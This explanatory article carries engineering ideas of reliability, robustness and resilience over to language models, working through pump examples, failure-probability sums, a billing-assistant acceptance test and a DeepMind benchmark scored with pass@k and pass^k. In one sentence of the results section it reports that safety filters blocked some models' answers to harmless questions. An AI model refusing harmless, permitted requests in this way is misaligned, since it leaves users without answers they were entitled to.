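# Reliability, robustness and resilience in generative AI: what carries over from engineering and what does not

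## What reliability, robustness and resilience mean in engineering

Engineers use the terms reliability, robustness and resilience to describe how far people can depend on a system. A reliable system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. A robust system keeps doing its job when those conditions change, and a resilient system recovers after a failure. Engineers developed these ideas for machinery, power grids and, later, computers. They now apply them to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or program code on request, but how much of the original meaning still applies is an open question.

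A basement pump in an apartment block shows how reliability, robustness and resilience differ. The pump is reliable because it lifts clean groundwater into a drain for eight years without stopping. In the ninth spring, a flood carries silt into the pit. The pump is not robust to dirty water, so it jams within the hour and the basement fills. The owners buy a heavier, more robust model that passes grit and tolerates low mains voltage, and it runs through the next two floods. Then its shaft seal fails on a holiday weekend. The building has almost no resilience, because no alarm sounds and the only supplier of the seal is abroad, so the basement stays flooded for three weeks.

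### Reliability as a probability

The standard definition comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment and publishes its vocabulary online. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval", under given conditions. These conditions include stress, surroundings and maintenance. The interval can be measured in time, operating cycles or distance, as long as whoever makes the claim states the unit. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015), quantifies this ability as the probability of performing as required between two moments, usually for an item that works at the start.

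Engineers write this probability as R(t). If T is the time at which the item fails, then R(t) = P(T > t), as in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001). R(t) starts at 1 and falls as t grows. The hazard rate, h(t), is the failure rate at age t among items that are still working. If 1,000 pumps are still working after five years and the hazard rate is 2% a year, about 20 will fail during the sixth year.

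In the simplest case, the hazard has the same value, λ, at every age. Then R(t) = exp(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. *Exponential*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends this model for the long middle stretch of a product's life, after the early breakdowns and before wear sets in.

*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) lists industry averages for motor-driven pumps at US nuclear power plants. Pumps in regular service fail about 2.26 times per million running hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so λt is 0.0198 and the chance of running through the year is exp(−0.0198), or 98%. Over ten years the chance is 82%. The mean time to failure is about 442,000 hours, or 50 years. The failure rate is essentially a count of failures divided by the total running hours of hundreds of pumps, so estimating it didn't require watching any pump for 50 years. An individual pump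 may well fail sooner than the mean, since under the exponential formula only 37% would still be running after 50 years. The formula also treats a pump that has run for forty years as if it were new, which few plant engineers would believe is accurate.

The standby pumps in the same study, which sit idle until needed, do not have a constant hazard. They fail at a rate of about 91 per million hours in the first hour after starting and about 8 per million hours after that. A pump can also fail to start, and the natural unit for measuring such failures is the demand, meaning one occasion when the system is needed. For pumps in regular service, Ma reports 7.86 failures per 10,000 starts, or one in about 1,270. A customer's question to a chatbot is more like a start than an hour of running.

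Availability differs from reliability in that it measures uptime divided by total time. A pump that trips once a month and restarts after a minute is available more than 99.99% of the time, but it can't be relied on to run for a month without interruption. A pump that runs for ten years and then waits a month for a spare part has an availability of only 99.2%, although for most purposes it is much more reliable. In the nuclear data, testing and maintenance take a pump and its associated equipment out of service 0.656% of the time, which leaves an availability of about 99.3%. Including the chances that a standby pump fails to start or stops during an eight-hour job, the chance that it won't deliver water in an emergency is roughly 0.7%, and nine-tenths of that comes from testing and maintenance.

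### Faults, errors and failures

All these formulas count failures, so they need a definition of failure. Computer scientists mostly follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service that the user receives departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

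Suppose a programmer gives the basement pump's controller a single byte to store the water level in centimetres. A byte can only hold values from 0 to 255, so this choice is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the water reaches 256 centimetres, the stored value wraps round to zero, which is an error. The controller then treats the pit as empty and switches the pump off during the flood, which is a failure. If a fresh sensor reading had overwritten the zero before the controller acted on it, the error would have disappeared unnoticed. The failed controller is in turn a fault in the pump system, whose own failure is a fault in the building's drainage.

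Avižienis and colleagues define failure by whether a system does what it is for, not by whether it meets its written specification. A service can therefore meet its specification exactly and still be unacceptable. In that case the specification itself contains a fault, which may become apparent only from its consequences. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They also distinguish failures that come with a warning from failures that do not. A level gauge that shows a plausible but wrong number may do more damage than a pump that stops and sounds an alarm, because the people reading the gauge carry on as before. A fluent but false answer from a chatbot is also a failure without warning.

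### Why hardware wears out and software does not

Two pumps of the same make that go into service on the same day will fail on different days. Bearings wear, insulation cracks, and small differences in metal and load affect when each pump fails, so it is natural to describe pump lifetimes with a probability distribution. Software does not wear out. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a design fault in an unchanging, deterministic program takes effect systematically, meaning that the same input in the same internal state triggers it every time. For example, the controller with the one-byte fault will stop its pump at 256 centimetres in every building that uses it.

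Engineers still attach probabilities to software for two reasons, which Zhao distinguishes. They do not know which inputs trigger failures, and they do not know which inputs will arrive. The randomness comes from how the software is used rather than from the machine. The controller's fault never causes a failure in a building where the water never rises above two metres, but it may cause one every other spring in a building on a flood plain. Because the same code can be more reliable in one setting than in another, reliability engineers want to know a system's operational profile, the mix of demands and conditions it meets in use.

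Counting bugs is therefore a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

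Whether spare parts help depends on whether a fault comes from wear or from design. If one pump fails to start once in 1,270 attempts and a second pump fails independently of it, both will fail together about once in 1.6 million. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Identical copies don't protect against a design fault that reliably reappears, because two controllers with the same one-byte variable switch off both pumps at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and usually guard against it by having separate teams build separate designs.

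The boundary is not as sharp as this suggests. Most of the faults left in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they depend on rare combinations of inputs, internal state and load, and are hard to reproduce. Retrying often works against these faults, as it does against a passing electrical disturbance. So even before generative AI, people who ran software could see failures that looked random.

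### Robustness and resilience

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as "dependability with respect to external faults". An external fault comes from outside the system's boundary, like the silt in the pit or a malformed message to a server, and usually does harm only if the system has an internal weakness. More loosely, robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or surroundings depart from normal. Under either definition, a claim of robustness should list the conditions it covers. The second basement pump was robust to grit and low voltage, but nobody had tested it against anything else. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), the systems engineer David Woods cites work by Carlson and Doyle from 2000 on systems that withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are fragile to unexpected ones. He argues that optimising a system tends to produce this pattern,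 improving average performance while increasing the share of big collapses.

Resilience is harder to define. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorts the uses of the word into four groups. Some people use it to mean rebound, the return to normal after a shock, and some use it as a synonym for robustness. Others mean what Woods calls graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness. A last group means an architecture that can keep adapting as the world changes.

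Rebound is the easiest to measure. In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed plotting the quality of a service, Q(t), as a percentage over time. An earthquake makes the curve drop, and repairs bring it back up. The loss of resilience is the area between the curve and the 100% line, which is the integral of 100 − Q(t) from the shock to full recovery. If a town's water supply falls to 40% of normal and climbs back evenly over ten days, the loss is half of 60 times 10, or 300 percentage-point days, the same as three days with no water. A supply that falls to zero and climbs back evenly in six days also has a loss of 300. The depth of the drop reflects robustness, and the time until full recovery reflects the speed of repair. The single figure combines the two, so it is useful to look at the curve as well.

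A recovery curve also assumes that the system has a normal state to return to and that the shock's effects are limited. Graceful extensibility concerns what happens past that limit. Every system has finite resources, so it can cope with only a limited range of events. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it beyond that range. By contrast, staff in a hospital emergency room respond to a mass-casualty event by changing how they work, bringing in other resources and reordering their priorities. Woods would measure this ability by the risk of saturation, meaning how much room for manoeuvre remains compared with what current and coming demands will need. The evidence is mainly case studies from hospitals, spaceflight, the military and large websites, and Woods provides no measure as convenient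 as λ. His account does explain why website operators deliberately study small failures, since the next breakdown will probably not resemble the last.

Spending on one of these properties can also leave less money for the others. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power lines, where composite poles withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and make recovery harder once they fail. When engineers assess the resilience of a chatbot or an online service, they can most readily check whether anyone detects a failure, whether they can limit its effects, and how soon acceptable service is back.

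### Reliability is not safety

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A basement pump that stops every week and sounds an alarm to call the caretaker is unreliable but harmless. A pump can run as specified for ten years without failing and still be dangerous, because it sends contaminated water into a neighbour's well. Making a system safer can make it less dependable in other respects. For example, a cut-out that stops an overheating motor may prevent a fire, but it also takes the pump out of service in the middle of a flood.

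The same distinction applies to AI. A model that often miscounts the syllables in a birthday poem is unreliable but harmless, while one that competently carries out a fraudster's request does harm even though, in a narrow sense, it has not failed. Zhao therefore treats reliability, safety and security (protection against threats, including deliberate attack) as separate claims that need separate evidence. A reliability figure can support an argument about safety, but only alongside an analysis of what could go wrong and how serious it would be.

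### How a language model produces text, and what an agent adds

A large language model (LLM) writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is then exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where z is a token's score and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so each draw affects the probabilities of the tokens after it.

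Suppose a shop's chatbot has written "Your refund will arrive within", and at a temperature of 1 the next token is "five" with probability 60%, "seven" with 25% and "ten" with 15%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "five" to 81%, while raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 47%. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the chatbot is always right if the correct answer is five days and always wrong if it is seven.

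This puts an LLM awkwardly between the pump and the controller. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not wear out, so the same model produces the first answer and the ten-thousandth. But because its answers are sampled, it can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. An input to a deterministic program either triggers a fault or does not, whereas each input to a sampled LLM has its own probability of failure. The fault is also hard to locate, because no line of code corresponds to the one-byte variable, and an unlucky draw from a reasonable distribution is not obviously a defect.

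An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and uses tools that can change things outside the model, such as files, databases or bookings. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes an agent as a closed loop in which the system takes in information, plans, acts and takes in the result, with memory and permissions that persist between steps. The loop creates new kinds of failure, such as choosing the wrong tool, relying on an outdated memory, skipping a check or retrying without end. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed in isolation. A wrong action is also harder to disregard than a wrong sentence, because it may already have deleted a file by the time someone notices.

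### The assumptions underneath

Zhao holds that LLMs require harder modelling but no change to the meaning of reliability. Pan and colleagues also keep the established methods but reinterpret some of the terms. Both positions depend on how far four assumptions can be relaxed, and engineers had already relaxed some of them for ordinary software.

One assumption is that somebody has written down what the system should do. A pump's data sheet gives how many litres a minute it should deliver, and to what height. For generative AI, a factual question may have a right answer, but the proper tone for an email depends partly on who is asking, as Zhao notes. Researchers also disagree about what the required function includes. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from unsound reasoning as a failure, and an honest refusal to answer as a success. By the definitions of Avižienis and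 colleagues, the unsound reasoning would be an error rather than a failure, because it never reached the user, unless the user also reads the reasoning and relies on it.

Engineers also need to be able to recognise a failure, which is easy when the failure is a wet basement. For an LLM, somebody must choose an oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The people or models that judge the outputs make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the measured failure rate.

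Reliability calculations depend mainly on the assumption of independence. Engineers make it both when they multiply the failure rates of two pumps to estimate the chance that both fail and when they treat each test as fresh evidence. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can provide far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gives the wrong answer.

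Finally, the system people use has to be the one engineers tested. A pump changes slowly through wear, but an LLM service changes whenever its operator edits the instructions, replaces the model or connects a new tool. Pan and colleagues want operators to document each change and retest whatever it affects, because the evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid.

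## Stating a reliability claim for a customer-support assistant

A specific example makes it easier to judge how far these assumptions can be relaxed. Zhao describes an assistant that handles billing disputes. It reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the relevant policy documents, answers questions and recommends passing difficult cases to staff, but it cannot change anything in the account. The company will accept the assistant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a conversation is below 2.5%. This bound is deliberately pessimistic. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the calculated bounds would equal or exceed the true failure probability.

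The 2.5% threshold is hypothetical, and nobody has validated the full assessment method that Zhao proposes. The example is still useful because it is hard to be vague in a claim of this form. Each demand is a whole conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a member of staff, gives up or reaches a set limit. A failure is serious if the assistant gives materially wrong billing advice, discloses private account information or reports a dispute as resolved when it isn't, but not if it only writes a clumsy sentence. The claim covers one group of customers and one version of the service, including its instructions, document search and filters, so changing the model would require a new assessment.

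A failure probability of 2.5% means that one conversation in forty fails seriously, on average. At that rate, a helpdesk with 1,000 disputes a day would have about 25 serious failures. If conversations fail independently, the chance of 100 in a row without a serious failure would be 0.975^100, or 8%. Engineers require safety equipment to be much more reliable. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the requirement for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station as one failure in 1,000 demands.

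### Failure probability as a sum

The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. There it concerns dangerous failures of a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown. Zhao writes it in a simplified form for software:

PFD = Σₓ P(x) · O(x, f(x))

x is one possible demand, such as a customer asking why a bill includes a late fee. P(x) is the probability of that demand under the operational profile, so common requests count for more than rare ones. f(x) is the system's response, and O is the oracle's verdict on that response, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Σₓ sums the products over every possible demand. Demands the system handles correctly add nothing, so the total is the share of actual use that ends in failure.

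For an LLM that samples its answers, the 1 or 0 becomes a probability. Suppose the billing assistant meets only three kinds of dispute:

| Kind of dispute | Share of conversations | Chance of serious failure | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained charge | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| Late fee | 25% | 2% | 0.50% |
| Cancellation partway through a month | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |

The PFD is 1.85%. More than half of the failures come from cancellations, although only one conversation in twenty concerns them.

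### How many conversations are enough

In practice the company doesn't know the chance of failure for each kind of dispute, so it has to draw test conversations at random from the operational profile and count the serious failures. Suppose that 119 independent conversations produce none. If the true failure probability were 2.5%, the chance of this result would be 0.975^119, or 4.9%, and if it were higher the chance would be smaller. Because 4.9% is under 5%, the upper 95% bound is below 2.5% and the company can accept the assistant. With 118 conversations the chance would be 5.04%, which is slightly too high.

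A test plan that allows one serious failure needs 188 conversations. A claim as strict as the one for Sizewell B would need 2,995 demands without a failure. Engineers have done such calculations for decades. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an annex to IEC 61508 on how much failure-free use different claims require. The standard offers this annex as guidance rather than a rule.

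An assistant with a true failure probability of 1%, well inside the limit, has only a 30% chance of passing the short test by completing 119 conversations without a serious failure. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer, but it can also be inconclusive. In Zhao's illustration, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, roughly what twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give. The company rejects the assistant because it has too little evidence to rule out a failure probability above 2.5%, although the result does not prove that the probability is that high. The same 1.8% estimate from about 1,450 conversations would bring the upper bound just under 2.5%.

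After a failed test, developers will naturally edit the assistant's instructions and try again. Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat corrected software as a new program and count only its failure-free use since the last fix, because a fix may introduce a worse fault than it removes. Repeating the test also makes it more likely that the assistant will pass by chance. If the edits make no difference and the true failure probability stays at 2.5% per conversation, the assistant has about a 40% chance of passing the 119-conversation test at least once in ten attempts.

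### When failures come in clusters

All these figures are valid only if the observations are independent. Suppose the company instead counts individual responses, and has 2,000 of them from 200 conversations of ten responses each. If the assistant misreads an account balance early in a conversation, its later answers will probably be wrong too. If ρ is the correlation between two responses in the same conversation, the equivalent number of independent responses is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of responses and m is the number per conversation. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 540. With a correlation of 1, it would be 200, because each conversation would amount to a single observation.

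The number of independent responses can reverse the company's decision. If 1.8% of the responses fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.4% with 2,000 independent responses but about 3% with 540.

Zhao avoids this problem by counting whole conversations, but conversations can also share a customer, a billing incident or an outdated policy page. If all 119 test conversations take place while the policy page is correct, they are poor evidence of how reliable the assistant will be in the week after someone edits it.

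In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues cleared the model's context before every task to make independence more plausible. They also asked a model about 300 questions in one continuous session. To represent the effect of memory, they then raised the success rate in their calculation from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. This shows how a different success rate would change the result, but not how much information is lost when answers depend on one another. They limit their method to tasks that start in a fresh session, which excludes agents and assistants that remember earlier tasks.

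### When the oracle is wrong

Somebody also has to decide which of the 119 conversations failed. An automatic check against the account records may catch a wrong balance, but whether advice was "materially" wrong is a judgement on which human reviewers disagree. Language models can judge more cheaply, but they have their own biases. Zhao lists tendencies to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. Complaints can't replace this review, because only some customers complain, and a customer who has received confident but false advice may not realise it. Zhou and colleagues, whose experiments Zhao cites, found that models trained to follow instructions were right more often but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of these errors.

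Even modest reviewer error rates matter in a test this small. If reviewers miss one serious failure in five, a true failure probability of 3.1% looks like 2.5%, and the company needs 149 clean conversations instead of 119 to support the same claim. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of good conversations, even a perfect assistant has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a flag.

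Zhao suggests that experts grade a sample of the conversations, so that the company can estimate how often a cheaper judge is wrong. Checking that several judges agree isn't enough, because they may share a bias. The company also has to include its uncertainty about the judges in its confidence bound, which will usually raise the bound. Zhao leaves open how many expert verdicts this would take, and whether error rates measured in one language or customer group apply to another.

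### When the mix of questions changes

If cancellations rise from 5% to 15% of the billing assistant's conversations and unexplained charges fall from 70% to 60%, the failure probability rises from 1.85% to 3.8%. That is above the threshold, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use test results from real models to show how the mix of tasks affects the combined success rate. Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates a success rate for each kind of task and weights these rates by the operational profile. It gives a range of results to reflect uncertainty about the assessor's starting assumptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and 55.2% on RACE-H (multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level). Its combined success rate is about 87% if RACE-H supplies 10% of the questions, 72%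 if it supplies 51.7%, and 59% if it supplies 90%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so its combined rate falls only from 89% to 85% as RACE-H's share rises from 10% to 90%.

Nobody measured these profiles, and the middle figure of 51.7% reflects the sizes of the two question sets rather than how people use the models. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o, which it ranks second of four models on RACE-H in one passage but last by a wide margin in its table of scores. The 55.2% therefore needs some caution, but the way the mix affects the result doesn't depend on it.

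The profile matters less when a system does about equally well at everything, or when the assumed mix is nearly right. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran simulations with a known true success rate of 58.6%. A simple estimate was off by 1.3 percentage points with weights based on dataset sizes, and by 0.8 points with the true weights. With ten times as much data, the errors were 0.5 and 0.7 points respectively, so the true weights gave no advantage.

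A company with a helpdesk can estimate its profile from past conversations. But people may ask a chatbot different things from what they ask a human, they phrase the same dispute in many ways, and rare disputes leave few records. Under Zhao's approach, the company would use a range of plausible profiles where the frequencies are uncertain. The difficulty predates LLMs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

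### Finding faults and estimating their frequency

Testers who want to improve the assistant try difficult cases, such as customers who cancel twice, bills in two currencies and contradictory requests. Zhao calls this debug testing, as opposed to acceptance testing, which uses representative demands to decide whether a system is good enough. If 60 of 500 difficult conversations fail, the company has 60 failures to investigate, but it can't conclude that 12% of its customers would meet a serious failure. Zhao considers benchmarks of deliberately hard tasks closer to debug testing, so their scores alone are weak evidence about failure in ordinary use.

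Adams's IBM data, reprinted by Littlewood, show that the rare faults testers may find contribute little to failures in use. Adams sorted each product's faults into eight classes by how often they surface. A fault in the rarest class surfaces about once in 5,000 years, and one in the most active class about once in 19 months. In the first product, the rarest class contains 34.2% of the faults and the most active class 0.7%. When each class's share of the faults is weighted by its rate, the most active class accounts for about 42% of the failures and the rarest for less than 1%.

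Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, adds that the data came from customers' reports between 1975 and 1980. If 1,000 customers run a product, a fault that each would meet once in 5,000 years will affect one of them about every five years. Ladkin also infers that statistical testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures, but this confuses a share of the faults with a share of the failures, and the rarest third of the faults hardly matter to any one customer.

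Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each further repair improves reliability less. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 failures. It was 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds and 130 failures, so it had risen less than fourfold with almost twelve times as much testing.

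A large number of faults found before release may be a good sign. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost none in operation. The testers may have examined those modules most thoroughly, but Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort to check this.

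A company can still use one set of tests for both purposes. If the tests cover cancellations ten times as often as customers raise them, an analyst can give each cancellation result a tenth of the weight. But weighting can't make up for a kind of dispute that nobody tested.

### Whether the concept survives

Much of the evidence supports Zhao's view that only the modelling has to change. Software engineers were already working on dependent tests and uncertain profiles before LLMs existed, and Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, listed a shift towards user-centred measures among their research priorities. The claim about the billing assistant also has the usual parts of a reliability claim: a required function, stated conditions and an amount of use. The PFD formula needed only one change, which was to replace the verdict of 1 or 0 with a probability.

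Deciding what counts as a failure is harder to carry over from engineering. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that LLMs have no explicit specification and that different people may count different things as failures. Billing is a favourable case because account records settle many of the questions. Even there, if the assistant passes a dispute to staff, the company may count that as a success while a customer who has already explained the problem three times may call it a failure. If a customer asks the assistant to draft a letter of complaint, there may be no record to check the letter against. Some customers want a firm letter, others want a polite one, and some won't know what they want until they read the draft.

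Zhao's answer is to state whose requirements the claim covers. If those requirements vary, the company can let the oracle vary with the customer and average over customers as well as demands. This average can hide large differences between customers. An overall failure probability of 2.5% could mean 1% for nine-tenths of the customers and 16% for the rest. If half the customers count every referral to staff as a failure, and the other half count every answer given without staff as one, an assistant that cannot tell them apart will fail about half the time whatever it does. That failure rate reflects disagreement among the customers more than any defect in the assistant.

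Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that their method could use scores between 0 and 1, which would avoid a forced choice between success and failure. But an average score is not the probability of working without failure, and an average of 0.975 could mean that every letter is slightly flawed or that one in forty is useless. They did test one change in the definition of success. On a set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 47.1% of the time when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when any of three attempts could count. Both definitions rely on the same automatic tests, so we can't infer from the small difference what happens when people disagree about what a good result is.

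Zhao leaves open whether independent assessors could reach consistent verdicts on the same claim. A company could test this by giving two teams the same definition of failure and the same 200 transcripts. The teams would probably agree about wrong balances and leaked account details, and Zhao's position looks sound for such failures. If they still disagreed about the letters after several revisions of the definition, better statistics would not help, because there would be no single failure probability to estimate.

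## Google DeepMind's test of easy questions asked repeatedly

Disagreement about what counts as a failure matters less when a question has one short answer that anyone can check. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, put 544 such questions to 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools.

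On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to answer four related questions correctly four times each, their average score was 85.8%.

### How DeepMind chose the questions

The team began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models and grouped them under 23 skills, such as counting objects or putting lists in order. It then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense or by looking, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to seem absurd. The team put each candidate question to five models from the first half of 2026, four times per model, and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

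The team used each question that survived as the "seed" of a family and wrote variants that test the same skill. The variants change surface details, such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and their answers may differ from the seed's. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture, while the variants use other pictures and ask about third letters, vowels or second consonants. A variant also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven.

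Four people then tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The team dropped every family whose seed was solved by fewer than three of them, and another 115 families after checking for ambiguities and wrong reference answers. That left 136 families of four questions, 79 of them with images. Individuals answered the remaining seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. The top models were more accurate than that on one attempt, although their scores also cover the variants. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so the stricter scores have no human equivalent.

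### Two ways to count repeated attempts

The exam measures repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. Both equal p for a single attempt, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

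In practice researchers don't know p. They know only that c of n attempts succeeded, and using c/n in place of p would overestimate pass^k on average. The usual solution is to consider every possible group of k attempts among the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three of five attempts succeed. There are C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups of three attempts. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%. Only two attempts failed, so every group contains at least one success and pass@3 is 100%.

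DeepMind uses six attempts and groups of four, of which there are 15. A question can therefore receive only these scores:

| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Family pass^4, the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores, estimates the chance of 16 right answers in a row, four to each question. If a model answers three questions perfectly and gets the fourth wrong once in six attempts, the family scores 33.3%. One wrong answer on each of two questions lowers the score to 11.1%. Family pass@4 is much more lenient, because it requires only one right answer among the 16. DeepMind averages both measures over the 136 families.

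The older measure, pass@k, comes from research on writing programs, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* traces it to Kulal and colleagues in 2019. One success in several attempts can be enough there, because automatic tests can show which program works. A customer returning a lamp has no such way to choose among several attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench*. They had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and checked whether each conversation left the company's database in the correct state and gave the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have completed some tasks almost every time.

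Both formulas assume that the attempts are interchangeable. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this holds only if earlier attempts don't change the conditions for later ones. An agent that has cancelled an order can't cancel it again until someone resets the database. DeepMind's exam avoids this problem because the models only write answers.

Researchers now use pass^k well beyond customer service. For example, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores. But *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only pass@1, often from a single run.

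### The scores

These are the results for the top five models, Anthropic's highest-scoring model and the model that came last:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
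| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

All of the top five reached 100% on family pass@4, and even Flash-Lite reached 98.8%. The stricter family pass^4 magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one attempt but by 29.4 points on this measure, which Kelly and colleagues say is to be expected when one error in 16 answers fails the whole family. The ranking is also less certain because the test has only 136 families, which leaves a margin of error of five or six points on most of the top scores.

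The scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Safety filters blocked some of the Anthropic models' answers to harmless questions, and DeepMind counted these refusals as failures. If it had counted them as successes, along with the few answers cut off by a length limit, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

### How one average can describe two different systems

Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time, so they have the same pass@1 score. The first is erratic, with a 97% chance of success on every question. The second has blind spots, so it is always right on 97% of the questions and always wrong on the remaining 3%.

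The erratic model's pass^4 is 0.97^4, or 88.5%, and its pass@4 is almost exactly 100%. For the model with blind spots, both figures are 97%, because repeating a question doesn't change the result. These are the two extremes for a model that averages 97%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when success rates vary, pass^k is at least the average rate raised to the power k. It also can't exceed the average rate, since a model can't succeed on all k attempts more often than on one.

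An engineer can do more about blind spots than about erratic failures. A question the model gets wrong every time is easy to reproduce, so the engineer can look for the cause, try a repair and see at once whether it worked. If no repair works, the system can pass questions of that kind to a person. The erratic model will probably answer correctly the next time it is asked a question it got wrong, and there is no particular kind of question to keep away from it. Asking again may help the erratic model, if somebody can tell which answer is right, but it doesn't help with a blind spot.

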